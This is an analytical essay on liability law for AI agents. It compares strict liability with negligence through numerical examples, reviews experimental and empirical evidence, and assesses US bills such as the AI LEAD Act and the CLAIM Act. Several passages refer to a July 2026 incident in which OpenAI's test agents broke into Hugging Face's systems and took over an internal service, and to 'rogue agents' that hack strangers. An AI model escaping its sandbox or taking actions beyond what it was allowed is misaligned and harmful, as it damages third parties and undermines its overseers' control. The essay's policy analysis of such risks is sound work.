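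A company's inability to pay and victims' failure to trace harm have different effects on precautions that limit the size of a loss. Suppose an untested agent has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $1 million control would reduce the harm to $60 million. A company with only $45 million would lose all of it if the harm occurred, with or without the control, so it won't buy the control. If the company can pay in full but victims trace only 45% of break-ins, the control reduces its expected damages from $4.5 million to $2.7 million, so the company buys it.

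### When courts accept customary care

Suppose every developer spends $2 million on testing and courts accept this as reasonable. Under negligence, these developers owe no damages, so they have no reason to spend $4 million. The total cost to society is then $7 million instead of $5 million. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay damages still spends $4 million, because following custom doesn't reduce what it owes.

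*The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to reject an industry's custom. But the victim would need to show that another $2 million of testing would have reduced the risk to 1%, which may be difficult if no developer has ever done that extra testing.

Courts do less damage if they require far too much testing. If they required $8 million of testing, the developer would instead spend $4 million and accept liability for the remaining harm, because the total cost would be only $5 million. As Shavell notes, a company that chooses to be negligent is in effect strictly liable. Courts might therefore do better to err on the strict side when they can't tell how much testing is reasonable, though a standard only slightly too high would lead to some wasted testing.

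### How many agents to release

Liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company does, which economists call its activity level. Suppose 100,000 customers would each pay up to $45 a year for the agent, so the developer could take in up to $4.5 million. Under strict liability, testing and expected damages would cost the developer $5 million, so it wouldn't release the agent. Under negligence, it would pay only the $4 million for testing, so it would release the agent and make a profit of up to $500,000.

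Shavell writes society's objective as *a(x, y) − y × l(x)*, where *x* is care, *y* is the level of activity, *a* is the benefit to the company after paying for care, and *l* is the expected harm from each unit of activity. A strictly liable company maximises the same expression. A company that meets the negligence standard ignores the expected harm, *y × l(x)*, so it expands until further activity brings it no benefit.

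If the agent doesn't benefit other people, releasing it causes society a net loss of $0.5 million a year, so stopping it is right. But if the agent also saves strangers $2 million a year by finding security flaws, strict liability prevents a release with a net benefit of $1.5 million a year. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a subsidy could solve this problem.

Ramakrishnan points out that a court could also treat the release itself as negligent. But no judge could reliably detect a difference of $0.5 million.

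The standards differ less if the agent harms its own customers. If customers understand the risk, they add $10 of expected losses to the $40 price and don't buy the agent, so the developer doesn't release it under negligence either. If they think the agent is harmless, they will pay up to $45, and only strict liability would stop the release.

Scale also changes how much testing is worthwhile. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) describes safety research as a durable precaution because it remains effective however much people use the machine. Suppose the developer runs ten times as many agents and the expected harm rises in proportion. The total cost of testing and expected harm is now $14 million with $4 million of testing, and $13 million with $8 million of testing. A strictly liable developer would increase its testing on its own, but under negligence it would keep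 spending $4 million until courts raised the standard.

### Whether to investigate and keep records

These calculations assume that the developer knows the risks. But it has to run tests to learn them, and the results may later help someone sue it. Ramakrishnan argues that liability therefore discourages developers from investigating, recording and disclosing risks. Even records of careful work may help a victim prove causation or obtain punitive damages.

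Makers of toxic chemicals have the same incentive. Ramakrishnan finds it more worrying in AI because developers have most of the expertise and society relies on them to discover what their models might do. Regulators also put less pressure on them to test than on companies in many other dangerous industries.

Strict liability gives developers a stronger reason than negligence does to avoid records that connect them to the harm. Suppose victims can trace every break-in to a wealthy developer if it keeps full logs, but only 45% if it keeps none. Under strict liability, the developer's lowest expected cost is $5 million with logs. Without them it is $4.25 million, which the developer reaches by cutting its testing to $2 million, and the chance of a break-in rises from 1% to 5%. A developer that meets a $4 million negligence standard pays $4 million with or without logs, so it has no reason to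 stop keeping them.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If it does, victims would find it harder to show that an attacker had used the model than if the developer ran it on its own servers and kept records. This gives the developer a reason to allow downloads, the riskier option, under both strict liability and negligence. But under negligence it also has to consider that a court might find the choice careless.

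Negligence gives developers a stronger reason than strict liability does to avoid research into better precautions. Suppose all developers spend $2 million a year on testing, and one of them could run a study that would show the benefits of spending $4 million. Under strict liability, the results would reduce its total annual cost from $7 million to $5 million. Under negligence, it avoids liability by spending $2 million as long as nobody knows that more testing would help. Once it has the results, a court may expect it to act on them, which would raise its costs to $4 million, so its lawyers might reasonably advise against the study.

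A negligence lawsuit can reveal some of this information, because the claimant has to find out what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan cites the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. His family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Under strict liability, claimants would have less need to investigate the company's conduct, though they would still have reason to if they wanted punitive damages.

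A due-diligence defence makes records of care more valuable, because the developer has to prove it was careful. If a developer spends $4 million on testing but can't prove it, its expected cost is $5 million, the same as under strict liability. Good records are therefore worth up to $1 million a year to the developer. The defence gives it much less reason to record warnings it ignored, so a court considering the defence should ask how the developer looked for incidents as well as what it did to prevent them.

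A duty to disclose incidents deals with that gap more directly. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a lawsuit if it had not discovered and disclosed the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. In the example with no logs, the extra damages would have to be about $122 million for each traced break-in to make up for the 55% that nobody traces. Ramakrishnan would also give independent experts or officials the power to check developers' investigations before any harm occurs.

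### When the operator can also take care

Suppose a booking company runs the developer's agent and could add a human check for $100,000 a year. If the developer spends $4 million on testing, the expected harm is $1 million, and the check would prevent $250,000 of it. The check is worth its cost, but if only the developer is liable, the booking company has no reason to pay for it unless its contract with the developer requires it.

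Guerra and colleagues propose a rule for cases like this called manufacturer residual liability. An operator pays for accidents caused by its own negligence, a negligent victim may have to bear the loss, and the manufacturer pays for everything else. Parisi states in *Liability or no liability?* that the manufacturer pays even if the machine had no defect. The booking company would face $1 million of expected damages without the check, so it would spend the $0.1 million to include it. The developer would bear the remaining $0.75 million of expected harm, which gives it a reason to keep looking for better precautions.

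A careful operator owes nothing under this rule, so it may use the agent too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest the manufacturer could charge for each use. If the agent makes a million bookings a year, a fee of 75 cents per booking would cover the developer's expected damages. Safer agents would have lower fees, and the developer would have a reason to update or withdraw older ones. This seems practical for agents that run on the developer's servers, but it wouldn't work for models that people download and run themselves, because the developer can't measure their use or make them install an update.

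The manufacturer would also have a reason to make the agent keep good records, since it avoids paying if it can prove that the operator was negligent. Those records could help courts, but the same defense could also encourage the manufacturer to add approval steps mainly to shift blame to the operator, creating the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes.

Guerra and colleagues limit their model to machines over which a human operator has some control. The rule adds little when one company is both operator and manufacturer, as OpenAI was in July. OpenAI would pay as the operator if it had been negligent and as the manufacturer if it hadn't, so it would in effect be strictly liable unless Hugging Face had been careless too.

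Shavell proves that when the injurer and the victim both affect the risk, no liability rule based on their care and the harm can lead both to the best level of activity. For that, each would have to bear the whole loss, but any damages the injurer pays reduce the victim's loss.

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) applies this reasoning to crashes between driverless cars. Passengers can't drive carelessly, but they decide how safe a car to buy and how far to travel. Suppose two cars crash and each owner loses $25,000, a total cost to society of $50,000. If each manufacturer is strictly liable for the damage its car does to the other, it pays $25,000 and recovers this through a charge per mile. Owners are compensated for their own losses, so through these charges each bears only $25,000 of the $50,000. Each would also bear $25,000 without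 any liability, so in this model strict liability does nothing to make cars safer or reduce travel.

Under a fault-based rule, manufacturers would make their cars safe enough to avoid liability, but people would still travel too much because each would bear only their own $25,000 loss. Shavell proposes making manufacturers strictly liable but having them pay the damages to the state. Each owner would then bear their own loss and pay for the other owner's through the mileage charge, so they would take the full $50,000 into account.

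The problem Shavell describes could arise between two companies whose trading agents can harm each other, but not when an agent breaks into a gym's system, because the gym isn't running an agent that puts the developer at similar risk. In the gym case, ordinary strict liability would still give the developer a reason to take care. Guerra and colleagues also object that victims have little reason to sue if the state gets the damages. This objection is stronger for software agents than for cars, because a crash is obvious, while a victim may discover a break-in only by looking for it.

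## Checking the predictions against evidence

No study seems to have measured whether a liability rule changes how much an AI developer tests its agents before release. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which students play for small sums, and from studies of drivers, doctors, pilots and manufacturers whose liability changed when the law changed. Some of this work supports the prediction that liability makes people more careful, but the evidence is much less useful for choosing between strict liability and negligence.

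### Care in the laboratory

In the standard accident model, strict liability and negligence produce the same care if courts set the right standard and the injurer can pay. Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, had participants choose how much to spend on preventing an accident. The two rules did not work equally well, according to the summary in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013). Under negligence, participants complied with the standard steadily over 35 rounds, as long as it was at the best level or not too far above it. Under strict liability, they spent too much in the early rounds and too little in the last ones.

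One possible explanation is that negligence gave participants a target, while strict liability left them to work out the best level of care themselves. AI developers don't yet have such a target, because courts have not decided how much testing an agent needs. The experiment also had no real victim, since an accident only cost the injurer money.

Angelova and colleagues ran an experiment in which accidents had a victim. First, 180 students at the University of Jena earned money by doing sums. In each of up to ten rounds, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money. A player could spend one unit of currency to cut the chance to 1%. Under strict liability, the player had to compensate the victim after any accident. Under negligence, the player paid only if they had not bought the precaution. The table shows how often, on average, players bought it.

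| Rule | Player could compensate the victim in full | Player could not |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% |

Liability made players more careful, and the small difference between the two rules could easily be chance. But the model predicted a larger effect, with nobody buying the precaution without liability and everybody buying it with liability. Many players protected a stranger even when they had nothing to lose. Players who described themselves as selfish were less likely to do this, and liability changed their behaviour the most. A company under commercial pressure may act more like the selfish players, in which case liability would affect it more than these averages suggest.

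The experiment was a weak test of whether insolvency reduces care, though it is often cited as evidence that it doesn't. The precaution cut the risk by four percentage points, so under strict liability it was worth buying for anyone who stood to lose more than 25 units. The model predicts different behaviour under the two rules only for a player with between 20 and 25 units, and even the players who couldn't compensate their victims had at least 35. A developer with $45 million that might cause $100 million of harm can be in the same position as a player in that range, so the results offer little reassurance that it would take care.

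*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* reports an experiment in which insolvency did reduce investment in safety. Two firms jointly caused the harm and could spend money to reduce its size but not its likelihood. The result fits the model's prediction for precautions that limit the size of a loss.

Who receives the money may also matter. In the experiment in *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020), an accident cost the victim 300 points and the injurer had to pay 270, either to the victim as damages or to a charity as a fine. About half of the 308 participants were potential injurers, and they spent about 25% more on care when the money would go to the victim, although the cost to them was the same. Shavell's proposal that makers of driverless cars should pay damages to the state assumes that the recipient makes no difference. *Law and Norms* adds that liability seems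 to make people give more weight to losses they won't have to pay for, with some evidence that this effect is stronger under strict liability than under negligence.

Much of this may not apply inside a company. A student who takes another student's money knows that someone in the same room will go home with less. A manager approving a release may never learn the name of anyone the agent harms, and the company will pay the damages.

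### How people judge a machine's mistakes

How developers respond to negligence liability also depends on the standard that judges and juries apply. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI system recommended a treatment. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care gave the doctor no similar protection. An operator who overrules an agent may therefore still be blamed when things go wrong.

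That study tested the standard for a person using AI, not for the AI itself. *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, compared people's reactions to the same act by a person and by a machine. People tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If jurors did the same, a negligence trial about an agent's conduct could come close to strict liability, because they would treat the break-in itself as the fault. But the participants were giving moral opinions, not following a judge's instructions. In other American experiments, mock jurors who were told to apply the negligence standard often did so, though not when the case involved an innocent accident with a chemical.

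Awad and colleagues found in a 2020 study of semi-automated cars that when a person and a machine share control and both make mistakes, people tend to blame the person more. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, which is consistent with this finding, although a single verdict proves little. If the pattern holds for software, developers have another reason to add approval steps that mainly shift blame to users.

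### What happened when the law changed

Motor insurance provides one of the largest tests outside the laboratory. By 1975, 16 US states had adopted no-fault systems, in which a crash victim's own insurer pays and the victim has less right to sue a careless driver. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They estimated that the limits on lawsuits increased road deaths by about 6%. Most of these states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so Cohen and Dehejia estimated the effect of insurance coverage separately and found that wider coverage also increased deaths.

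*Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021), an overview of earlier reviews, lists six studies that found more fatal accidents under no-fault car insurance, with increases of 2% to 15%, and five that found no effect. Drivers already have a reason to be careful that developers lack, because they can die in their own crashes. If liability still affects how they drive, it might affect developers more. But these studies compare negligence with weaker liability, so they can't show whether strict liability would do better than negligence.

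The evidence on doctors is less encouraging. Many American states have capped the damages that injured patients can win, which should make doctors less careful if liability deters. Six of eight studies of caps on non-economic damages, such as damages for pain, found no association between the caps and the quality of care. The other two found that some patients did better under caps.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the American military, where serving personnel treated at military hospitals can't sue over their care but their families can. In *Defensive Medicine*, they found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of what doctors do because of liability may therefore protect the doctors rather than their patients. AI developers could likewise respond to liability by adding warnings and approval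 steps that don't make their agents safer. But military doctors don't normally pay damages themselves, so the result may not apply to a company that does.

Patients rarely make claims, so the weak results for doctors don't refute the economic theory. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that only 2% to 3% of patients harmed by negligence file a claim, and that about half of those receive money. If victims of break-ins recovered damages that rarely, a developer whose agent might cause $100 million of harm would expect to pay at most about $1.5 million per break-in. It would have no financial reason to spend even $2 million a year on testing under either standard. Van Rooij and Brownlee also describe a laboratory game in which damages equal to the harm failed to keep players cooperating unless claims were likely enough or the amount was tripled.

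Van Rooij and Brownlee find clear support for deterrence only among company directors. In seven studies, companies whose directors had insurance against shareholder lawsuits took more risks, for example by overpaying for other companies. Directors resemble AI executives more than drivers or doctors do, but the harm in these studies fell on the directors' own shareholders, not on strangers. The link between insurance and risk-taking may also arise because directors who already planned to take risks bought more insurance. Interviews with people in the industry found that insurers did not monitor how these companies behaved, which casts doubt on proposals that rely on insurers to supervise developers.

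Liability can also make the users of a product less careful, because they expect somebody else to pay. In 1994 Congress exempted the makers of small aircraft from most claims once a plane was 18 years old. The makers had designed these planes long before, so reaching the age limit could change only what owners and pilots did. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and found that accidents became less likely once the exemption applied to a plane. People flew these planes less often and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, puts the reduction in the probability of an accident at about 13.6%.

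The study is better evidence for making careless operators pay part of the cost than for the idea that protecting AI developers from lawsuits would make agents safer. A pilot who can't sue still has a strong reason to avoid a crash, but if a booking assistant damages a gym's system, the booking company may lose nothing unless it is liable too. A developer can also keep improving a model that runs on its own servers, whereas an aircraft maker could do little about a plane it had sold 18 years earlier.

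The strongest evidence that liability can stop useful products comes from medical implants. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant market, even where the devices had caused no trouble. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, examined US medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, but patenting of the polymers did not fall significantly. Congress exempted the suppliers from most liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

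The developer of a general-purpose model is in a similar position to DuPont. If agents for hospitals bring in little of its revenue but many of its lawsuits, it may stop supplying the companies that build them. Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI, because small companies may go bankrupt when sued and leave their supplier as the only defendant with money. They estimate that the lost implants were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the cost of the injuries that some of those implants would have caused.

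Liability doesn't always have this effect. Galasso and Luo cite a study of large American companies in the 1980s, which found that those with higher liability costs did more research, and their own earlier finding that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over a type of device led the defendants and their competitors to introduce fewer new products of that type. The companies did not cut back on other types of device, and they patented as much as before. The danger therefore seems greatest when liability falls on a supplier that can easily leave the market.

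Congress took a different approach with childhood vaccines, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market. Since 1988, people who say that a covered vaccine injured them have had to claim first from a public fund. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Galasso and Luo cite research by Amy Finkelstein that associates this scheme and two other vaccine policies with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies increased demand directly, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of protection from lawsuits. The tax is the same however safe a vaccine is, so it doesn't give manufacturers an incentive to make vaccines safer. Regulators provide some of that incentive by requiring vaccines to pass clinical trials before sale. A similar fund for AI agents would need another source of that incentive.

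Most of these studies examine what happened when liability fell. Many proposals for AI would increase liability, which may not have an equal and opposite effect. A company may keep an existing testing department after liability falls, but a company without one would have to decide whether to build it when liability rises.

### What insurers and AI companies have done

Insurers could give developers a reason to test their agents by charging careful developers less. But Douglas cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is "silent", meaning that the policies neither include nor exclude it. Insurers haven't yet priced these risks, so a company that tests its agents thoroughly may pay the same premium as one that doesn't. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI.

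Some insurers have prepared to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to do so. Anat Lior, who teaches law and advises an insurer, told Douglas that she doesn't expect exclusions to spread as they did when cyber-insurance began, because AI has so many uses. She expects insurers to rethink their policies only after a large loss.

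Other insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a model before covering it, so it could in principle charge less for a safer one. This is closer to what the theory requires than silent cover, but there is no good public evidence yet that such policies have changed how anyone tests a model.

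It is equally hard to tell how far liability has changed the behaviour of AI companies. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It was then defending *Garcia* and similar lawsuits, but its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July intrusion, but the agents had also taken over one of its own internal services, so it had good reason to do this even if nobody could sue.

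Copyright provides a clearer example. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages, provided the customers had used its built-in filters. Such claims ordinarily require no proof of fault, and Microsoft said it was responding to customers' worries about them. The arrangement resembles the manufacturer residual liability that Guerra and colleagues propose, because the developer pays if the operator has been careful. It also gives customers a financial reason to leave the filters on.

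## Writing the standard into a statute

Legislators have to choose a standard before anyone has good evidence of how AI developers respond to liability. If they do nothing, courts will choose one case by case, and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI in ways they didn't intend. A statute can settle the standard sooner, but a drafter who writes "strict liability" decides very little unless the text also states who is liable, for which violations, and with what defences.

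### The proposals

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue agents. The bill would amend the main US hacking statute. An operator would be liable if it knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the risk that its agent would do damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Liability would be both criminal and civil.

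Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers liable for harm their agents cause, even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the draft aims to make it easier for third parties to sue.

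The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. The text on Congress.wiki requires a claimant alleging defective design to prove that the developer failed to use reasonable care. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes the fourth ground as strict liability. The Act therefore contains both fault-based and strict liability, and a developer's liability for a break-in would depend largely on which standard a court applied.

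The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has written a model bill for legislatures to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, but only for catastrophes.

Two other bills would reduce liability. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers of the most powerful models from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers of tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. PYMNTS reports that developers would have to publish their models' specifications and that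 the professionals would stay responsible for their own advice. NBC News reports that the protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

### Who is liable

A statute that names only the developer puts the duty on the company that can fix every copy of the agent at once, but it gives the booking company little reason to add a human check. If the statute names everyone, the gym can sue more defendants, but each will blame the others, and their contracts may decide who finally pays. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers already use contracts to push liability onto small companies that can't test or fix the model. Its bill would exempt operators and users, and would void contracts that make them cover the developer's liability.

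Under the AI LEAD Act, an operator is normally liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the operator is liable in its place and can try to recover the money from the developer later. This would help a gym with a claim over a booking assistant that runs on a foreign company's model, because the gym could claim against the booking company instead. The booking company's right to recover from an insolvent developer would be worth very little, but the risk of bearing the loss gives it a reason to choose a developer that can pay.

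A drafter has probably made the wrong party liable if developers begin releasing agents through subsidiaries with no money, or if operators regularly pay for break-ins they could not have prevented.

### Which violations

The AI Agent Accountability Act covers hacking, which makes the rule fairly clear, but it would miss an agent that defrauds a stranger by email or signs its user up for an unwanted sponsorship. The AI LEAD Act covers many kinds of harm, so it applies only if someone has been harmed. Neither approach does much about a break-in that the victim never notices.

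The Future of Life Institute's bill selects cases by the size of the harm instead. It applies when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes $1 billion of property damage, whether in one event or over twelve months. The new rule therefore leaves out small developers and small accidents. If each break-in caused $500,000 of property damage, a developer's agents would need to commit 2,000 of them in a year to reach the threshold. Until then, victims would still have their existing claims but would have to prove fault or a defect.

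Thresholds also produce strange results for cases close to them. If strict liability applied only at 100 deaths or more, a developer whose agent killed 99 people could escape it even after taking the same precautions as one whose agent killed 100. A threshold is in the wrong place or shouldn't exist if lawyers spend a trial arguing about how to count injuries instead of about what the agent did.

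The Illinois bill would begin to protect developers at roughly the same numerical thresholds where the Institute's bill would hold them strictly liable. Its definition of critical harm also includes disasters caused by a model that, acting on its own, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The two bills therefore conflict on developers' liability for the worst violations an agent could commit.

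### Under what mental state

Hawley and Murphy's bill would solve the main problem with prosecuting OpenAI, which is that nobody there meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. Liability would depend on what the company knew about the agent and what safeguards it used. Prosecutors could find evidence of both in people's decisions.

A statute's exact wording can decide whether a developer is liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley, two days before the bill's announcement, described a plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design. A developer who honestly believed its safeguards worked would not be reckless. Under "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards", that belief would protect the developer only if it was reasonable.

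For civil claims, the lower standard of "should have known" seems right, since it is close to ordinary negligence and doesn't reward developers for staying ignorant of problems. It is harder to defend for prison sentences. The Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care even for criminal negligence, and Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. A drafter could keep "should have known" for damages and company fines but require recklessness for prison sentences.

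The mental element is probably too demanding if prosecutors never bring a case despite repeated break-ins. It may not be demanding enough if security engineers refuse to approve even well-contained tests, which developers use to learn what their agents can do.

### Who has to prove it

Usually the claimant must prove carelessness, and the AI LEAD Act keeps that rule for design claims. The Future of Life Institute objects that "victims can't prove what they can't see", and would not require proof of carelessness or a defect. A legislature can also require the developer to prove that it took care, as Canadian law does for defendants charged with many regulatory offences.

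Suppose agents damage 100 gyms. The developer was careless in 60 cases, but the records show whether it was careless in only half of the careless cases and half of the careful ones. If the gyms must prove carelessness, 30 of the 60 gyms harmed by carelessness win and the other 30 wrongly lose. If the developer must prove care, all 60 win, but so do 20 gyms that were harmed despite good precautions. Moving the burden of proof to the developer therefore reduces wrong results from 30 to 20. If the developer had been careless in only 40 cases, moving the burden would increase wrong results from 20 to 30.

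Nobody knows what share of break-ins are due to carelessness, so the better reason for moving the burden of proof to the developer is that the developer keeps the records. If developers keep fewer logs after a statute passes, its drafter should reconsider who has to prove what.

### Which defences count

A drafter can bar particular defences. The Institute's bill would bar the defence that the AI acted on its own, as section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code does. Barring other defences is harder to justify. If a developer can prove that nobody could have prevented a break-in, holding it liable anyway may compensate the victim but can't make the developer more careful.

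A safe harbour goes further, because it protects any company that meets conditions set in advance. Developers can find out before release whether they have done enough. Under a reasonable-care duty, courts and juries usually decide what was reasonable after the accident has happened. Fathom argues that such a duty could be an excellent way to govern AI, but that it could also hamper innovation without making society much safer.

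*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported decisions on technology and found that courts consistently resist treating compliance with a standard as decisive. A statutory safe harbour would therefore change the law considerably, and its conditions should justify that change.

The conditions in Illinois and in the RISE Act mostly concern disclosure. A developer could publish a report on its agents' hacking ability without doing anything to contain the agents. It would also have reason to write a bland report, since a frank one might help prove recklessness. Disclosure makes more sense in the RISE Act, because a doctor who reads about a model's weaknesses can decide not to use it, while a stranger whose computers an agent attacks has no such choice.

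A condition based on conduct, such as hiring independent experts to attack the sandbox before each test, would be better. But agents change faster than statutes, and a safe harbour has failed if developers pass every listed check while their agents keep breaking in.

### Caps, insurance and funds

A cap can keep a useful supplier in the market and make its liability easier to insure. It also removes the incentive to prevent losses above the cap. Suppose an agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $30 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so the precaution is worth buying. If damages are capped at $1 billion, the developer expects to pay only $10 million a year, so it won't buy the precaution.

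The Illinois bill favors developers more than a cap would, because a qualifying developer would pay nothing. It would also create an odd incentive, since a developer that had met the conditions might owe $900 million for a disaster just below the threshold and nothing for one above it.

Congress capped liability for nuclear plants and required them to carry insurance, but the main AI proposals focus on who is liable and rely on defendants to pay from their own resources. That may be adequate for the Future of Life Institute's bill, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, because few poor companies can build them. It is less adequate for the CLAIM Act if a small developer's agents can cause large losses. Repeated unpaid judgments would be a warning sign for drafters.

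Suing over a small loss costs more than the claim is worth. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a Washington Post columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. The report compares ordinary liability, safe harbours and no-fault compensation, and its author, Iskandar Haykel, favours combining them. A no-fault fund could refund such losses quickly, but, like the vaccine fund, it would need some other way to prevent them.

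### What happens to state law

A developer can't easily train a different model for each American state, which is the best argument for a single federal rule. The danger is that Congress will replace state laws with something weaker.

The AI LEAD Act would avoid this by overriding only state laws that conflict with it, and would let states give people stronger protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a more complicated compromise in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would give developers and operators a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft would override some state rules on AI but permit stronger ones, and a general clause could preserve many ordinary consumer-protection claims.

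Senate negotiators have gone further, with a draft that would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Congress is also divided over whether technology companies should owe a duty of care in other areas. Axios notes that a Senate bill on children's online safety includes one, while the version the House passed leaves it out.

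Trahan has also worked with Representative Jay Obernolte on the Great American AI Act, another discussion draft. According to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. ArcaMax reports that for three years the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about using them.

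That distinction would be hard to apply in some cases. California's SB 53 looks like a law about development. Ordinary negligence law probably isn't, because it applies to everyone, even when a gym complains that a developer trained its agent badly. Developers would surely argue otherwise. Logue would avoid the argument by having the federal compensation scheme replace all state claims for the injuries it covers, but that scheme guarantees victims a payment in exchange. Congress would be making a poor trade if it took away state claims and years passed before anyone could collect under the new law.

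### The proposals applied to the July intrusion

The table assumes that each proposal had been in force in July 2026.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | What the accuser must prove | What defence remains | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | OpenAI, as operator, developer or both | As operator, that it knew of or recklessly disregarded the risk of hacking; as developer, that it should have known its agents could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards | As operator, that it honestly believed its fixes had removed the risk; as developer, that its safeguards were reasonable | Announced in October 2026; not law |
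| CLAIM Act | OpenAI, as developer | That its agents caused the harm | That the agents did not cause the loss; reasonable care is no defence | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | OpenAI, as developer | Careless design or an unreasonably dangerous defect, and resulting harm | That the design was reasonable and the agents were not defective | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Probably nobody | Harm above the catastrophe threshold | None needed, since the harm was too small; other claims remain | Model text, July 2026 |
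| Illinois SB 3444 | OpenAI, if ordinary law makes it liable | Whatever ordinary law requires | Ordinary defences only, since the harm was too small for the shield | Introduced in 2026; not law |
| RISE Act | OpenAI, if ordinary law makes it liable | Whatever ordinary law requires | Ordinary defences only, since no professional was using the agents for a client | Introduced in 2025; not law |

Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, OpenAI would find it hard to deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, because it was measuring their hacking ability. The case would depend on the sandbox, the monitoring and the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. The bill would also help Hugging Face recover its losses, because the existing hacking statute counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offence as a loss. Hugging Face could therefore avoid the dispute in negligence law over purely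 financial harm.

Under the CLAIM Act, the quality of those precautions would not affect liability. How much the act would help Hugging Face depends on whether the final text counts investigation costs as harm.

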